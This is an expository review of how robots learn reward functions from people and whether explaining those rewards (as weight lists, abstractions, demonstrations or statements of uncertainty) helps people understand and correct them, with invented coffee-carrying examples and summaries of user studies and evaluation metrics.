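# Whether explaining a robot's learned reward helps people understand and correct it

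## Learned rewards and the ways a robot can explain them

Reward learning is a family of methods that robots use to infer what a person wants from what that person does. The person might guide the robot's arm through a task, pick the better of two motions on a screen, or push the arm away when it comes too close. The robot uses these actions to infer a reward function, a rule that gives each possible behaviour a score, and then looks for the behaviour with the highest score. Engineers struggle to write this rule by hand. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of driving, where it is hard to write equations for safe behaviour, and a cautious driver would want different equations from an aggressive one.

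A robot can infer the wrong reward without anyone noticing. The teacher sees only motion, and may not discover the mistake until the robot spills something. A reward explanation is anything the robot says or shows to convey its learned reward or its uncertainty about that reward. Researchers have tried explanations including sentences, bar charts and videos of the robot at work. Experiments have to test whether any of these makes someone a better teacher, but the answer depends a good deal on what the robot has learned and how it learned it.

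### A score built from features and weights

Much of the research on explaining rewards uses a weighted sum. The robot starts with a list of features, which are measurable aspects of behaviour such as distance to a laptop. Each feature has a weight, a number that says how much the feature counts and in which direction. For a trajectory ξ (one complete course of motion), the reward is

R(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + wₖφₖ(ξ)

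where φ₁(ξ) is the amount of the first feature that the trajectory accumulates from start to finish, w₁ is the weight on it, and so on through all k features. The robot can measure every φ. The weights are what it has to learn from people. As for the list itself, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, note that engineers may write it by hand, train a network to produce it, or extract it from a large language model that has a description of the task. In their simulation of a robot arm carrying coffee, four features matter: distance from a laptop, distance from a person, height above the table and how upright the cup stays.

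A weighted sum can represent complicated rewards because each feature can be as complicated as needed, as Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) argue in defence of the linear form in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*. This doesn't make the reward easier to explain, because a person who can't understand a feature learns nothing from its weight. Some recent robot rewards have no list of features and weights. The systems in *Robometer* (2026) and *RoboReward* (2026) are large trained models that evaluate video of a robot directly, and the experiments in *RoboReward* suggest that even small errors in the reward can noticeably harm what the robot learns.

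### Getting the weights from people

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well. The observed behaviour is typically a demonstration (a trajectory that a person produces to show the robot what to do), and the robot searches for a reward function under which it would have scored well. Each demonstration constrains the weights. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, writes this constraint as an inequality in which the demonstration's feature totals minus those of an alternative, multiplied by the weights, must be zero or more. If the result were negative, the alternative would have been better and a competent demonstrator would have chosen it.

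Many sets of weights can satisfy the same inequalities. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) calls this degeneracy and treats it as the central difficulty. Setting every weight to zero, for instance, gives all trajectories the same score, so the demonstrated one ties for best. The paper proposes heuristics that favour the reward that most sharply separates the demonstrated behaviour from the alternatives. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) proves that a learner can perform nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward function, without recovering that function. This is enough for a robot that only has to perform, but a robot that also has to explain itself may behave well and still report weights that differ from the teacher's.

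Robots can also ask comparison questions, in which the robot shows two trajectories and the person picks the better one. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active preference-based learning of reward functions*, used these questions because people find some motions hard to demonstrate (an arm with many joints, an aggressive driving manoeuvre) and find it hard to say how many points a motion deserves. Choosing between two options is easier, but each answer carries at most one bit of information. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe how, for linear rewards, an answer divides the space of possible weights in two and rules out one side. In their example, a robot has to cross a room with a rug in it. If one route goes over the rug, the other goes around it, and both reach the goal, the robot learns from the person's choice what they think about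 the rug but nothing about the goal.

Real people sometimes pick the worse option, so discarding a whole side after every answer would be rash. The usual fix is the noisily rational model, also called the Boltzmann model, in which people choose better trajectories more often but not always. For a comparison between A and B it reads

P(person picks A) = exp(βR(A)) / [exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B))]

β measures how reliably the person follows their own reward. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always pick the option with the higher score. Jeon and colleagues use the same formula for demonstrations, except that the denominator sums over every trajectory the person could have produced. The robot starts with a probability distribution over plausible weights. After each answer, it uses Bayes' rule to shift probability towards the weights that made the answer likely. A careless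 answer moves the estimate slightly in the wrong direction, but later answers can correct it.

The model has known faults. *LESS is More* (2020) shows that its predictions depend on how many similar options are counted. Suppose a person can go left or right and both routes are equally good, so the model gives each a probability of 0.5. If two more near-identical routes are counted on the right, the predicted chance of going left falls to 0.25, though nothing about the person has changed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the broader objection that random noise can't describe all the ways people fall short of the best choice. One of those ways is divided attention, which matters a great deal for robots that carry coffee.

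### An invented example: coffee, a laptop and a person

Suppose a robot can take either of two paths to carry a cup of coffee across a table. It judges each path by its clearance from a laptop and its clearance from a person, both scored so that higher is better. The teacher cares equally about both, so the intended weights are 1 and 1. The robot has learned the correct weight for the person but a weight of only 0.1 for the laptop.

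| Path | Laptop clearance | Person clearance | Score with intended weights | Score with learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.92 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.78 |

The teacher prefers B by 1.5 to 1.1. The robot takes A, by 0.92 to 0.78, and carries hot coffee close to the laptop.

The weight may have come out so low because the person wasn't paying attention to the laptop while demonstrating. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a very similar case. A person demonstrating the task concentrates on keeping the cup upright and not hitting anything, and passes the laptop at varying distances because controlling everything at once is hard. The data look just as they would if the person didn't care about the laptop. The paper models this by replacing the single β with one for each feature, so that what the demonstrations reveal about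 the laptop depends on the product of the laptop's β and its weight. When attention to the laptop is near zero, the product is near zero whatever the weight is, so the robot can't tell from those demonstrations whether the person was distracted or indifferent. A feature is underspecified when it matters to the person but their teaching has left it unclear.

Asking the teacher to compare A and B might have revealed the error. If β is 5, a teacher with the intended weights would pick B about 88 times in 100. If β is 1, that drops to about 60, and the robot would need many more answers to be confident.

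Suppose a bystander watches the robot take path A. If they don't know that B was possible, they learn very little, since A might be the only way across. If they know about B and know which two features count, they can apply the same inequality the robot applies to people: A beats B only if the laptop weight is no more than a third of the person weight. A bystander who does this calculation learns that the robot counts the laptop for less than the person, and can rule out the intended weights. They still can't tell whether the laptop weight is 0.3, 0.1, zero, or a negative number that would make the robot seek the laptop out.

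The difference shows up in other situations. In a second room, the same robot might have to choose between path C, with clearances of 0.1 from the laptop and 0.8 from the person, and path D, with clearances of 0.6 and 0.7. With a laptop weight of 0.3, D scores higher, by 0.88 to 0.83. With a weight of 0.1, C scores higher, by 0.81 to 0.76. Someone who had watched only path A could not predict which path the robot would choose.

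Huang and colleagues point out that, in real domains, some situations reveal more about a robot's reward than others. A self-driving car on an empty motorway keeps its lane at the speed limit however it trades safety against speed, so a passenger could ride for hours without learning whether it drives cautiously or aggressively. The passenger learns far more by watching it merge in front of another car, or brake and merge behind it.

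### Why explain a reward at all

Explanations are meant to close a gap that Habibian and colleagues describe between what the robot has learned and what the person thinks it has learned. A teacher who knows what the robot has learned incorrectly can focus the next lesson on that. In their example, a person teaching a car to drive on motorways may, without feedback, demonstrate a mix of passing, lane changes and merging. If the person knows that the car is uncertain about merging, they can demonstrate merging several times. In the coffee case, a teacher who learns that the laptop weight is 0.1 can keep exaggeratedly far from the laptop in the next demonstration. Without that information, they might repeat the kind of all-round demonstration that caused the problem.

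Teaching a robot well often requires different behavior from performing the task well. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, gives an example with two equally rewarding places on a map. An expert who goes straight to the nearer one makes it hard for the robot to infer that the other is just as good, so a teacher visits both. To choose the more informative route, the teacher has to keep track of the robot's current estimate of the reward. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, doubt that people can always do this unaided. They propose that the robot report its estimate so that the teacher doesn't have to work it out.

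For all its appeal, this argument needs three separate steps to hold:

- **Understanding.** The person has to take in what the explanation conveys, for example that the robot counts the laptop for a tenth of what it counts the person.
- **Prediction.** The person has to work out what this means in practice, for example that the robot will choose A over B.
- **Correction.** The person has to produce a demonstration or an answer that moves the weight the right way.

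Any of these can fail while the others succeed. Sanneman and Shah warn that someone may understand every feature and weight and still be unable to turn them into a plan. Sanneman's later *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023) found some statistical support for separating the first two. It analysed people's scores on four measures of agreement with a machine's reward and found two components, one for sharing the machine's features and weights and another for sharing its choice of behaviour. Correcting a reward can also be hard for someone who understands it. If the laptop weight went wrong because steering a cup past several hazards is hard, a teacher who learns of the error still has to steer the cup past them.

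### What there is to explain

A robot with a learned reward could explain the reward's features and weights, the behaviour they lead to, and the parts of the reward it is still unsure of. Sanneman and Shah's 2021 classification covers the first two. They call an explanation *feature-space* if it describes the reward through its features and their weights, and *policy-space* if it describes the reward through actions (a policy is the robot's rule for what to do in each situation). Each category has three kinds of explanation. The examples below continue the invented coffee case.

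| Category | Kind | What the coffee robot would present |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-space | Direct reward | The full list: laptop clearance 0.1, person clearance 1 |
| Feature-space | Feature subset | Only the heaviest item: person clearance 1 |
| Feature-space | Abstraction | One broader idea, "safety", standing for both clearances |
| Policy-space | Trajectory demonstration | Its best path, A, perhaps followed by its worst |
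| Policy-space | Policy summary | Short clips of the moments where a wrong move would cost most |
| Policy-space | Reward decomposition | Bars showing that A earns 0.02 for the laptop and 0.9 for the person |

Reward decomposition separates the reward a machine expects to collect into types. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested a version with non-experts, showing them bars for each type.

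The direct list is the most complete, but Sanneman and Shah note that a person may not be able to keep many features in mind at once, and that the features may mean nothing to anyone but the engineer. Subsets and abstractions are easier to take in, but the coffee case suggests that they can hide the error a teacher needs to correct. The robot's mistake is a weight that is too small, so a summary of its heaviest features leaves out the one the teacher needs to see, and "safety" hides the laptop inside a category that sounds fine. Policy-space explanations spare people the numbers but leave them, like the bystander, to infer the robot's reward from its motion. For an experiment, Sanneman and Shah hypothesized that feature-space explanations would do better in simple settings and policy-space ones in complicated settings.

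All six kinds present the reward as if the robot had settled it, but a robot can also explain what it is unsure about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the robot uses a fixed template to produce sentences such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop". Such a sentence gives no weight and shows no path, but the teacher has to predict little from it, and it identifies the feature that needs another lesson, if the robot has picked the right one. A robot can also convey uncertainty without words, through the pair of trajectories it chooses to ask about. Habibian and colleagues describe a robot learning to assemble a chair that offers two motions, which both pick up the chair leg but carry it to different places. An attentive person could infer that the robot has learned to grasp the leg but not where to put it.

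Researchers hold four different views about which of these is worth giving to people. The first is that the robot should tell people the reward directly. Sanneman and Shah's experiments in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) support this view. Direct information worked well for both simple and complex rewards, although rewards with more features left people with a higher workload (the effort they report) and a poorer understanding. Huang and colleagues would have the robot show well-chosen behaviour, because they think people need a feel for the trade-offs it makes and don't need the equation. A third view is that the robot's questions can serve as the explanation, since a person already answering them can pick up what the robot has learned and where it is still uncertain. The fourth view doubts that explanations help much at all. Narayan,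 for example, observed that people's understanding of subtle robot behaviour seems to stop improving even after several kinds of teaching aid.

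## How researchers test whether someone has understood a reward

People can feel they understood an explanation and still be wrong about the robot, so researchers need tests with right and wrong answers. Sanneman and Shah reviewed earlier experiments in 2021 and found no standard test. Some researchers had asked participants to predict what a machine would do, and others had asked only whether the explanation was helpful. Sanneman and Shah proposed using four tests together. In all four, an answer is correct if it matches the robot's reward, even if that reward is faulty. For example, a teacher who wants the coffee robot to avoid the laptop still has to answer as the robot would.

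### Two tests of features and two of behaviour

In the free response test, participants describe in their own words how the robot makes decisions. Researchers turn each description into a set of features and a set of pairwise rankings, such as "the person counts for more than the laptop". The feature sub-selection test asks for the same information with a list as a prompt. Participants pick out the features they think the robot uses (the list includes some it doesn't use) and give each one a relative weight. Both tests use the same formula:

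score = items in both the participant's set and the robot's set / items in either set

An item is one feature or one ranking. The score ranges from 0 to 1, and a wrong item lowers it by increasing the denominator.

The formula uses rankings, so it ignores how far apart the weights are. A participant who thinks the coffee robot's laptop weight is 0.9, when it is 0.1, still ranks the laptop below the person and gets full marks. That participant would wrongly expect the robot to take path B.

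The other two tests are about behaviour. In preference elicitation, participants see several trajectories and pick the one the robot would score highest, and their score is the share they get right. In the best demonstration test, they produce the trajectory that they think the robot would score highest. The score is one minus the normalised regret:

score = 1 − [R(ξ*) − R(ξᴴ)] / R(ξ*)

R is the robot's reward, ξ* is the robot's best trajectory and ξᴴ is the participant's. The numerator is the regret, which is the reward lost by not following the best trajectory. Dividing it by R(ξ*) puts it on the same scale as the other tests.

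This formula can give a high score to a poor demonstration. If the robot gives path A 0.92 and path B 0.78, a participant who demonstrates B scores 0.85 despite choosing the wrong one of two paths. The formula also fails when the reward consists of penalties. If the best trajectory earns −2 and the participant's earns −4, the score is 2, although a perfect demonstration scores only 1. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) instead divides the regret by the gap between the best and worst possible trajectories. If A and B are the only paths, the participant who demonstrates B now scores 0. A best demonstration score therefore means little unless the researchers say which version they used.

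Sanneman and Shah also add the scores together. Their composite F is the sum of the two feature scores, P is the sum of the two behaviour scores, and C is F plus P. C can hide large differences between people, since someone with 0.6 on features and 1.8 on behaviour gets the same C as someone with those scores reversed.

### An invented participant who can choose but can't explain

Suppose the coffee robot uses three features and gives the most weight to distance from the person, less to keeping the cup upright and the least to distance from the laptop. The correct answer then has six items, the three features and their three pairwise rankings. A participant in the free response test says that the robot pays attention to the laptop and the person, and that the laptop matters more. This answer has three items, two correct features and one wrong ranking. The two answers share two items and contain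 seven different items in total, so the score is 2/7, or about 0.29.

The same participant then answers ten comparison questions and picks the robot's preferred path in nine. This is unlikely to be luck, because someone guessing between two options would get nine or more right only about 1% of the time.

A participant who ranks the hazards wrongly might still get nine out of ten because most of the questions are easy. Suppose that in nine of them, one path stays farther from both the laptop and the person, and the cup is equally upright on both paths. The participant will choose correctly whichever hazard they think matters more. Only the tenth question makes them choose between staying farther from the laptop and staying farther from the person, and their wrong ranking leads them to the wrong answer. Sanneman and Shah try to avoid easy quizzes like this by choosing the questions they expect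 to reveal the most. Nine out of ten on a quiz full of such trade-offs would be harder to dismiss, and might mean that the participant has a feel for the robot's choices that they can't put into words.

The 0.9 is evidence only that this participant can predict the robot's choices between pairs of paths like those in the quiz. The 0.29 is a reason not to rely on their account of why the robot makes those choices. This unreliability would matter a great deal if the participant had to correct the robot. Someone who thinks the robot already puts the laptop first has no reason to teach it more about laptops, and might spend the next demonstration keeping well away from people.

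A low free response score can also have a less worrying cause. The participant may have left out the cup because it seemed too obvious to mention. If they then select it from the list in the sub-selection test, the omission reflects how people write descriptions more than what this person knows.

### Feature alignment and policy alignment

A participant might do well on one kind of test and badly on another. Sanneman and Shah (2023), in *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming*, examined whether scores on such tests measure different things. Sanneman's thesis describes an experiment with human participants followed by a factor analysis, a statistical method that groups scores into components when they rise and fall together across participants. Each score has a loading on each component, which measures how closely the two are related.

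The analysis produced the two components mentioned earlier, which Sanneman calls feature alignment (agreement on features and weights) and policy alignment (agreement on behaviour). Sanneman and colleagues report that the behaviour scores had weaker loadings than the feature scores, which they attribute to the extra work of turning a reward into a plan.

The word "alignment" can be misleading here because researchers can use the same scores to compare the robot's reward with either what a person wants or what the person thinks the robot has learned. A teacher who correctly reports that the coffee robot has a laptop weight of 0.1 has excellent feature alignment in the second sense but poor alignment in the first.

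The validation supports reporting the two kinds of score separately. It gives weaker support for treating either as a precise measurement, because it divided only four scores between two components. A factor analysis also can't show that people with high scores make better teachers.

Later experiments by Sanneman and colleagues show more clearly how the scores can diverge. In one, 51 people completed a survey about a five-by-five grid in which each square had a reward between −1 and +1. The explanations were heat maps that grouped the squares into regions. Some maps were faithful to the reward and others were nearly useless. The researchers calculated how much error each map would leave in a prediction of the reward. Participants then ranked features by importance and drew the best path they could. Both scores fell as the error rose, but the ranking score correlated more strongly with it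 (−0.83 and −0.97 for the two reward functions tested) than the path score did (−0.68 and −0.63).

A second survey, completed by 47 people, used rewards that depended on how blue a colour was. Participants collected coloured samples along a path. Worse explanations still went with worse rankings, though the correlations weakened to −0.47 and −0.40. Path scores had no significant relationship with the quality of the explanation. Sanneman and colleagues point out that some participants guessed the best path even when the explanation contained no useful information. Participants also had to translate between the heat map and a separate grid where they drew their paths. A good path score in such a small task is weak evidence that someone understood the reward, and researchers need to know how well people would do with no explanation.

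### What the four tests miss

Sanneman and Shah limit their proposal to linear rewards, in which every feature has one fixed weight. If a robot's reward depends on the laptop only when the cup is full, the laptop has no single place in a ranking of features, so the feature tests have no correct answer. The behaviour tests still work, because they need only a score for each trajectory. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) similarly uses a measure that compares a person's ranking of trajectories with the ranking a reward function produces. In its small user study, 55% of participants who saw only the candidate reward functions did no better than random at selecting ones that would improve behaviour.

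The sub-selection test can only detect mistaken beliefs about the features it lists. If a participant thinks the robot is avoiding the laptop's power cable, and the cable isn't on the list, the test will miss that belief, though a free-response test might detect it. Neither test will reveal that the robot lacks a feature the teacher cares about, because researchers score both against the robot's own features.

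Some explanations contain the answers to the test. Someone who has read "person 1, laptop 0.1" can score full marks on a test about features by repeating it. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, raise this problem for tests in which people predict a machine's next action or its goal. Researchers have to leave the answer out of the explanation, even if a user would benefit from having it. The same problem affects comparisons between types of explanation, such as the one in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, so a direct list of weights needs to do well on behaviour tests too.

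A different weakness of behaviour tests is that they don't separate what people know about the reward from what they believe about the world. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) shows that people's feedback can reflect mistaken beliefs about how an environment works, and that standard reward learning methods can treat those mistakes as preferences. A participant who wrongly thinks the robot's arm can't reach around the laptop may know every weight in the reward and still demonstrate the wrong path.

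The tests also don't measure whether people remember the explanation. Sanneman and colleagues asked their questions right after each scenario, and the 2021 proposal includes no delayed test. Someone who corrects a household robot a week after teaching it has to remember the explanation or see it again.

### Asking people whether they understood

Questionnaires are much easier to run than these tests, so many studies simply ask people whether an explanation was clear or whether they trust the robot. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, compared such answers with measured understanding (XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning). They trained agents to play the video game Ms. Pacman with four different rewards. One agent earned points for eating dots, and another lost points for every moment it stayed alive.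 A hundred people saw explanations of the agents' decisions and had to say which of the four goals each agent had. They also rated their confidence, how easy the task was and how well they understood the explanation.

| Explanation | Correct answers (guessing gives 25%) |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Text and a chart of the rewards the agent expects | 34.9% |
| A sentence describing the next action | 28.7% |
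| An image highlighting what influenced the next action | 22.5% |

People's ratings of ease and understanding did not correlate with their accuracy for any type of explanation. With the videos, more confident answers were more often right, but with the sentences describing the next action, accuracy fell as confidence rose. With the highlighted images, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals.

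Even measured scores can overstate how well people understand an agent's decisions. The chart of expected rewards did much better for the agent trying to lose a life, at 50.5%, than for the other agents. Towers and colleagues note that it was the only agent with negative rewards, so people could identify it from the sign alone.

Some evidence supports using questionnaires. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) developed one for explainability and found that its results correlated with measures of how people and machines work together. This is a reason to check a questionnaire against performance before relying on it. Gyevnar and Towers would keep subjective questions alongside objective ones because the subjective ones record people's preferences. Those preferences matter even when people understand a robot, for example if they find it exhausting to teach.

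Researchers also need to measure trust separately. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, studied a robot that adapted to each person's values. When the robot had no good initial estimate of those values, adapting led to high trust and made people think performance was better, but the team's objective performance stayed the same. If the researchers had collected only ratings, they would have reported that performance improved.

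### Measuring the next lesson

A teacher can pass all four tests and still fail to correct the robot. To find out whether an explanation helps with correction, researchers have to let the robot learn from the person's next demonstration or answer, then evaluate the resulting reward. The right response also depends on whether the person is showing understanding or correcting the robot. In the best demonstration test, a participant who understands the coffee robot should demonstrate path A, because the robot prefers it, while a teacher correcting the same robot should demonstrate path B.

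In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues measure how well the robot recovers the intended reward from people's next demonstrations. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues measure how well the robot recovers it from people's answers to comparison questions, and separately collect ratings of ease, clarity and preference.

Researchers disagree about how to score a recovered reward. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) divides most existing measures into two groups. Some compare the learned weights with the intended ones, often by treating each set as an arrow and taking the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. A cosine of 1 means the arrows point the same way. Other measures calculate how much reward the robot's new behaviour earns under the intended weights.

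The coffee example shows why the choice matters. Suppose the teacher wants the robot's laptop weight to match the person's, which is 1. One lesson raises the robot's weight from 0.1 to 0.3, and another raises it from 0.1 to 0.5. The two rooms are the ones described earlier.

| Laptop weight | Cosine with intended weights | Regret in first room | Regret in second room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
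| 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

The lesson that raised the weight to 0.3 would seem to have achieved nothing if a researcher tested the robot only in the first room, but it would look like a complete success in the second. The cosine shows steady progress, but not when the robot will stop carrying coffee past the laptop.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that if the cosine is below 1, however slightly, there is no general limit on how much reward the robot might lose. They also simulated navigation, driving and drink-serving tasks with randomly chosen weights, and found average correlations of only 0.41 to 0.45 between the cosine and the reward earned. Studies of correction therefore need to report both kinds of measure and test behaviour in situations that the teacher didn't use for the lesson.

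Real users can't list the true weights behind their preferences, so researchers can instead hold back some of a person's answers to comparison questions and check how well the learned reward predicts them. The result depends on which questions they hold back. A set as easy as the invented participant's quiz would make a poor reward look good.

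## The case for telling people the reward directly

When a robot's reward is a weighted sum, the features and weights define it completely. Someone who has both, and can estimate the features of a path, can work out how the robot would score that path, even in a room the robot has never entered. Any other explanation gives people a consequence of the weights, from which they have to infer the weights themselves. The bystander who watched the coffee robot take path A could conclude only that the laptop weight was at most a third of the person weight. If they had read "laptop 0.1, person 1", they would have known both weights exactly.

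The amount of guessing grows with the number of features. If the person weight is fixed at 1 and the bystander knows only that the laptop weight is between −1 and 1, each choice the robot makes between two paths can at best halve that range. The bystander would have to watch at least five choices to narrow it to a width of 0.1. With four features, the bystander has three weights to work out relative to the fourth, and the minimum rises to 13 choices. These minimums assume perfectly chosen examples and an observer who draws every correct conclusion. Real observers do worse. Merker and colleagues found that people who watched rollouts (runs in which the robot carries out what its current reward recommends) frequently misidentified the feature they needed to teach, while people who were told its name overwhelmingly reported emphasising it.

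A teacher can't interpret a list of weights without knowing the units of the features. If a robot reports "laptop 1, person 1" but measures the laptop's clearance in metres and the person's in centimetres, it counts the person a hundred times as much as the laptop. The teacher also needs some idea of what the right weights are. Someone who cares equally about the laptop and the person will see at once that 0.1 is wrong, but might not object to 0.7, because people find it hard to put numbers on what they want.

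### What happened when people got the full list

Sanneman and Shah compared many types of explanation in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*. They varied the complexity of the rewards, meaning the number of features, and measured both what people understood and how hard they had to work. Direct information was effective at every level of complexity. Abstractions, which replace several features with one broader idea, were the next best at supporting understanding.

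The two most effective types of explanation both describe features, and direct information kept working as the number of features grew. Sanneman and Shah had expected descriptions of behaviour to work better than direct explanation in complicated settings.

The list had a drawback, because full or nearly full information was associated with a higher workload. In the most complex settings, abstractions were associated with a lower workload, and people also rated them more favourably. An engineer who cares only about understanding would therefore choose the list, but one whose users are tired or busy might accept somewhat less understanding and use an abstraction to reduce their workload.

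One reason for caution is that the list has a built-in advantage on tests about features. Another is that Sanneman and Shah's 2022 experiments measured understanding and workload, not whether reading the list helps people teach a robot better.

The later experiments that Sanneman reports in *Transparent Value Alignment* varied the number of features, the number of tasks a person had to perform while receiving the explanation, and the number of agents (robots or programs) that shared the work. Together, the results again suggested a trade-off between complete information and workload. The extra tasks matter for robot teaching because a person who guides a robot's arm while it explains itself is doing two things at once.

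Abstractions again looked promising, but the results showed that they have to suit the domain, the context and the user.

People also gave better ratings to scenarios with more agents. Sanneman suggests that several agents with simple, separate plans may be easier to follow than a few agents with complicated ones. If so, engineers could sometimes make a robot system easier to understand by dividing the job among more agents, without changing the explanation. But these ratings are people's own assessments, and in the Ms. Pacman experiment such ratings were unrelated to accuracy.

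### Why complete information can be too much

Sanneman and colleagues use a widely used theory of workload, the multiple resource model, which divides people's mental resources into separate pools that can run out independently. Listening and looking, for example, use different pools, so a teacher watching a robot's arm might cope better with a spoken list of weights than with the same list on a screen. When an explanation demands too much, people may take in only part of it, or none. If they take in none of a complete list, a single sentence they can absorb is more useful.

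More information doesn't always mean more work. Sanneman and colleagues cite experiments in which making a machine more transparent lowered workload, because people got information they needed, and others in which it raised workload or had little effect. Extra work may also be worthwhile, for example if a teacher spends two tiring minutes on a list of weights and then fixes the robot with one demonstration. The objection is strongest when the list is long and mostly irrelevant to the person's task.

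### Measuring what an abstraction leaves out

People can write abstractions by hand, but the quality then depends on the writer. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah proposed generating them automatically with the information bottleneck, a method that compresses data while keeping whatever helps to predict a chosen quantity. They were encouraged by research showing that, across many languages, the words for colours and family relatives come close to the best possible compromise between brevity and precision. "Crimson", for example, is more precise than "red", but a language with a word for every shade would be hard to use.

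To explain a reward, Sanneman and colleagues call the original features X, the groups in the abstraction Z and the reward Y. The method looks for the groups that maximise

I(Y;Z) − λI(X;Z)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. I(Y;Z) is how much the groups reveal about the reward. I(X;Z) is how much they reveal about the original features, and this is the abstraction's **complexity**. λ sets the price of each bit of complexity. As λ rises, the method merges more of the features, starting with those whose rewards are similar.

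Bits treat all mistakes alike, whether the listener is slightly wrong about a reward or wildly wrong. Sanneman and colleagues therefore judge an abstraction by its **distortion**, which is the average squared error that remains when someone uses the groups to predict the reward as well as possible:

D = (1/n) Σ (predicted reward − actual reward)²

A new invented example shows how the two measures behave. The coffee robot now loses points for every second that the cup spends above something a spill would damage. It loses 9 points a second above the laptop, 7 above a phone, 3 above a rug and 1 above a tablecloth. If each object is equally common, the possible explanations include these:

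| What the robot tells the person | Complexity (bits) | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop 9, phone 7, rug 3, tablecloth 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Laptop 9, phone 7, fabrics 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Electronics 8, fabrics 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Things on the left (laptop, rug) 6, things on the right (phone, tablecloth) 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Everything 5 | 0 | 10 |

How useful a short explanation is depends on how it groups the objects. "Electronics 8, fabrics 2" is half as complex as the full list and introduces a small error on each object. Grouping the objects by position is just as complex, but gives the listener little more information than a single average would.

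Even the good abstraction leads to some wrong predictions. Suppose one path takes the robot over the laptop for 2 seconds and another takes it over the phone for 2.5 seconds. The robot would lose 18 points on the first and 17.5 on the second, so it goes over the phone. A listener who has heard only "electronics 8" calculates losses of 16 and 20, and expects the robot to go over the laptop.

Automatic grouping can make a mistake easier for a teacher to find than categories that an engineer writes in advance. Suppose the robot has wrongly learned a penalty of 3 for the laptop. An engineer's category of "electronics" would combine the laptop with the phone and give an average penalty of 5, which doesn't show which of the two is wrong. The information bottleneck groups objects by the rewards the robot has learned. With two groups, it would leave the phone by itself and put the laptop with the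 rug and the tablecloth. This grouping is less complex than the engineer's (0.81 bits against 1) and less distorted (0.67 against 2.5). A teacher who sees the laptop listed with fabrics can spot the error. If the learned penalty were 6, however, the laptop would stay with the phone in a group averaging 6.5, and the teacher might not notice anything wrong.

### Testing complexity and distortion on people

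These measures are useful for designing explanations only if distortion reflects what people fail to understand and complexity reflects how hard they work. Sanneman and colleagues tested both connections in the heat map surveys, in which people ranked features and drew paths. Well-made maps become less distorted as they become more complex, so to vary the two measures separately, they also made maps that fitted the wrong reward. Some divided the grid into vertical strips. In the colour task, some grouped colours by how red they were, although the reward depended on how blue they were. These maps could be as detailed as the good ones and still predict the reward badly.

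Each task had 15 maps, with three ways of grouping at five levels of complexity, and each map had one to eight regions. Every participant saw two rewards. In the grid, one fell steadily with distance from the best square and the other was random from square to square. After each reward, participants also answered the six workload questions of the NASA Task Load Index.

Sanneman and colleagues also estimated how much distortion lowers people's scores, using a statistical model that allows for differences between individuals. In the grid, an extra 0.1 of distortion lowered the ranking score by about 0.09 and the path score by 0.22 (each out of 1).

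The model also predicts that, without distortion, people's path score would be practically perfect but their ranking score would be only 0.35. The maps may partly explain the low ranking score, since eight regions aren't enough to rank 25 squares completely. Even so, someone who can draw an excellent path across a map hasn't necessarily learned which features matter most, and a teacher needs to know that to correct a weight.

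The evidence on workload is weaker. Sanneman and colleagues examined each reward separately and found a clearly higher workload with more complex maps only for the random grid.

| Reward | Correlation between complexity and workload | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, random | 0.53 | below 0.001 |
| Grid, smooth | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Colours, smooth | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Colours, irregular | 0.18 | 0.11 |

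In an analysis that combined the two rewards within each task and allowed for individual differences, workload rose significantly with the number of bits in both tasks. In the grid task, the model starts from a workload of about 80 with a one-region map and adds 34 for each bit. In the colour task, it starts from about 156 and adds 39. The difference between the starting points is about as large as the effect of two bits. Its exact cause is unclear because the tasks and participants were different, but only people in the colour task had to carry information from the map to a separate grid. Displaying the weights on the robot's workspace might therefore help a tired teacher more than shortening the list.

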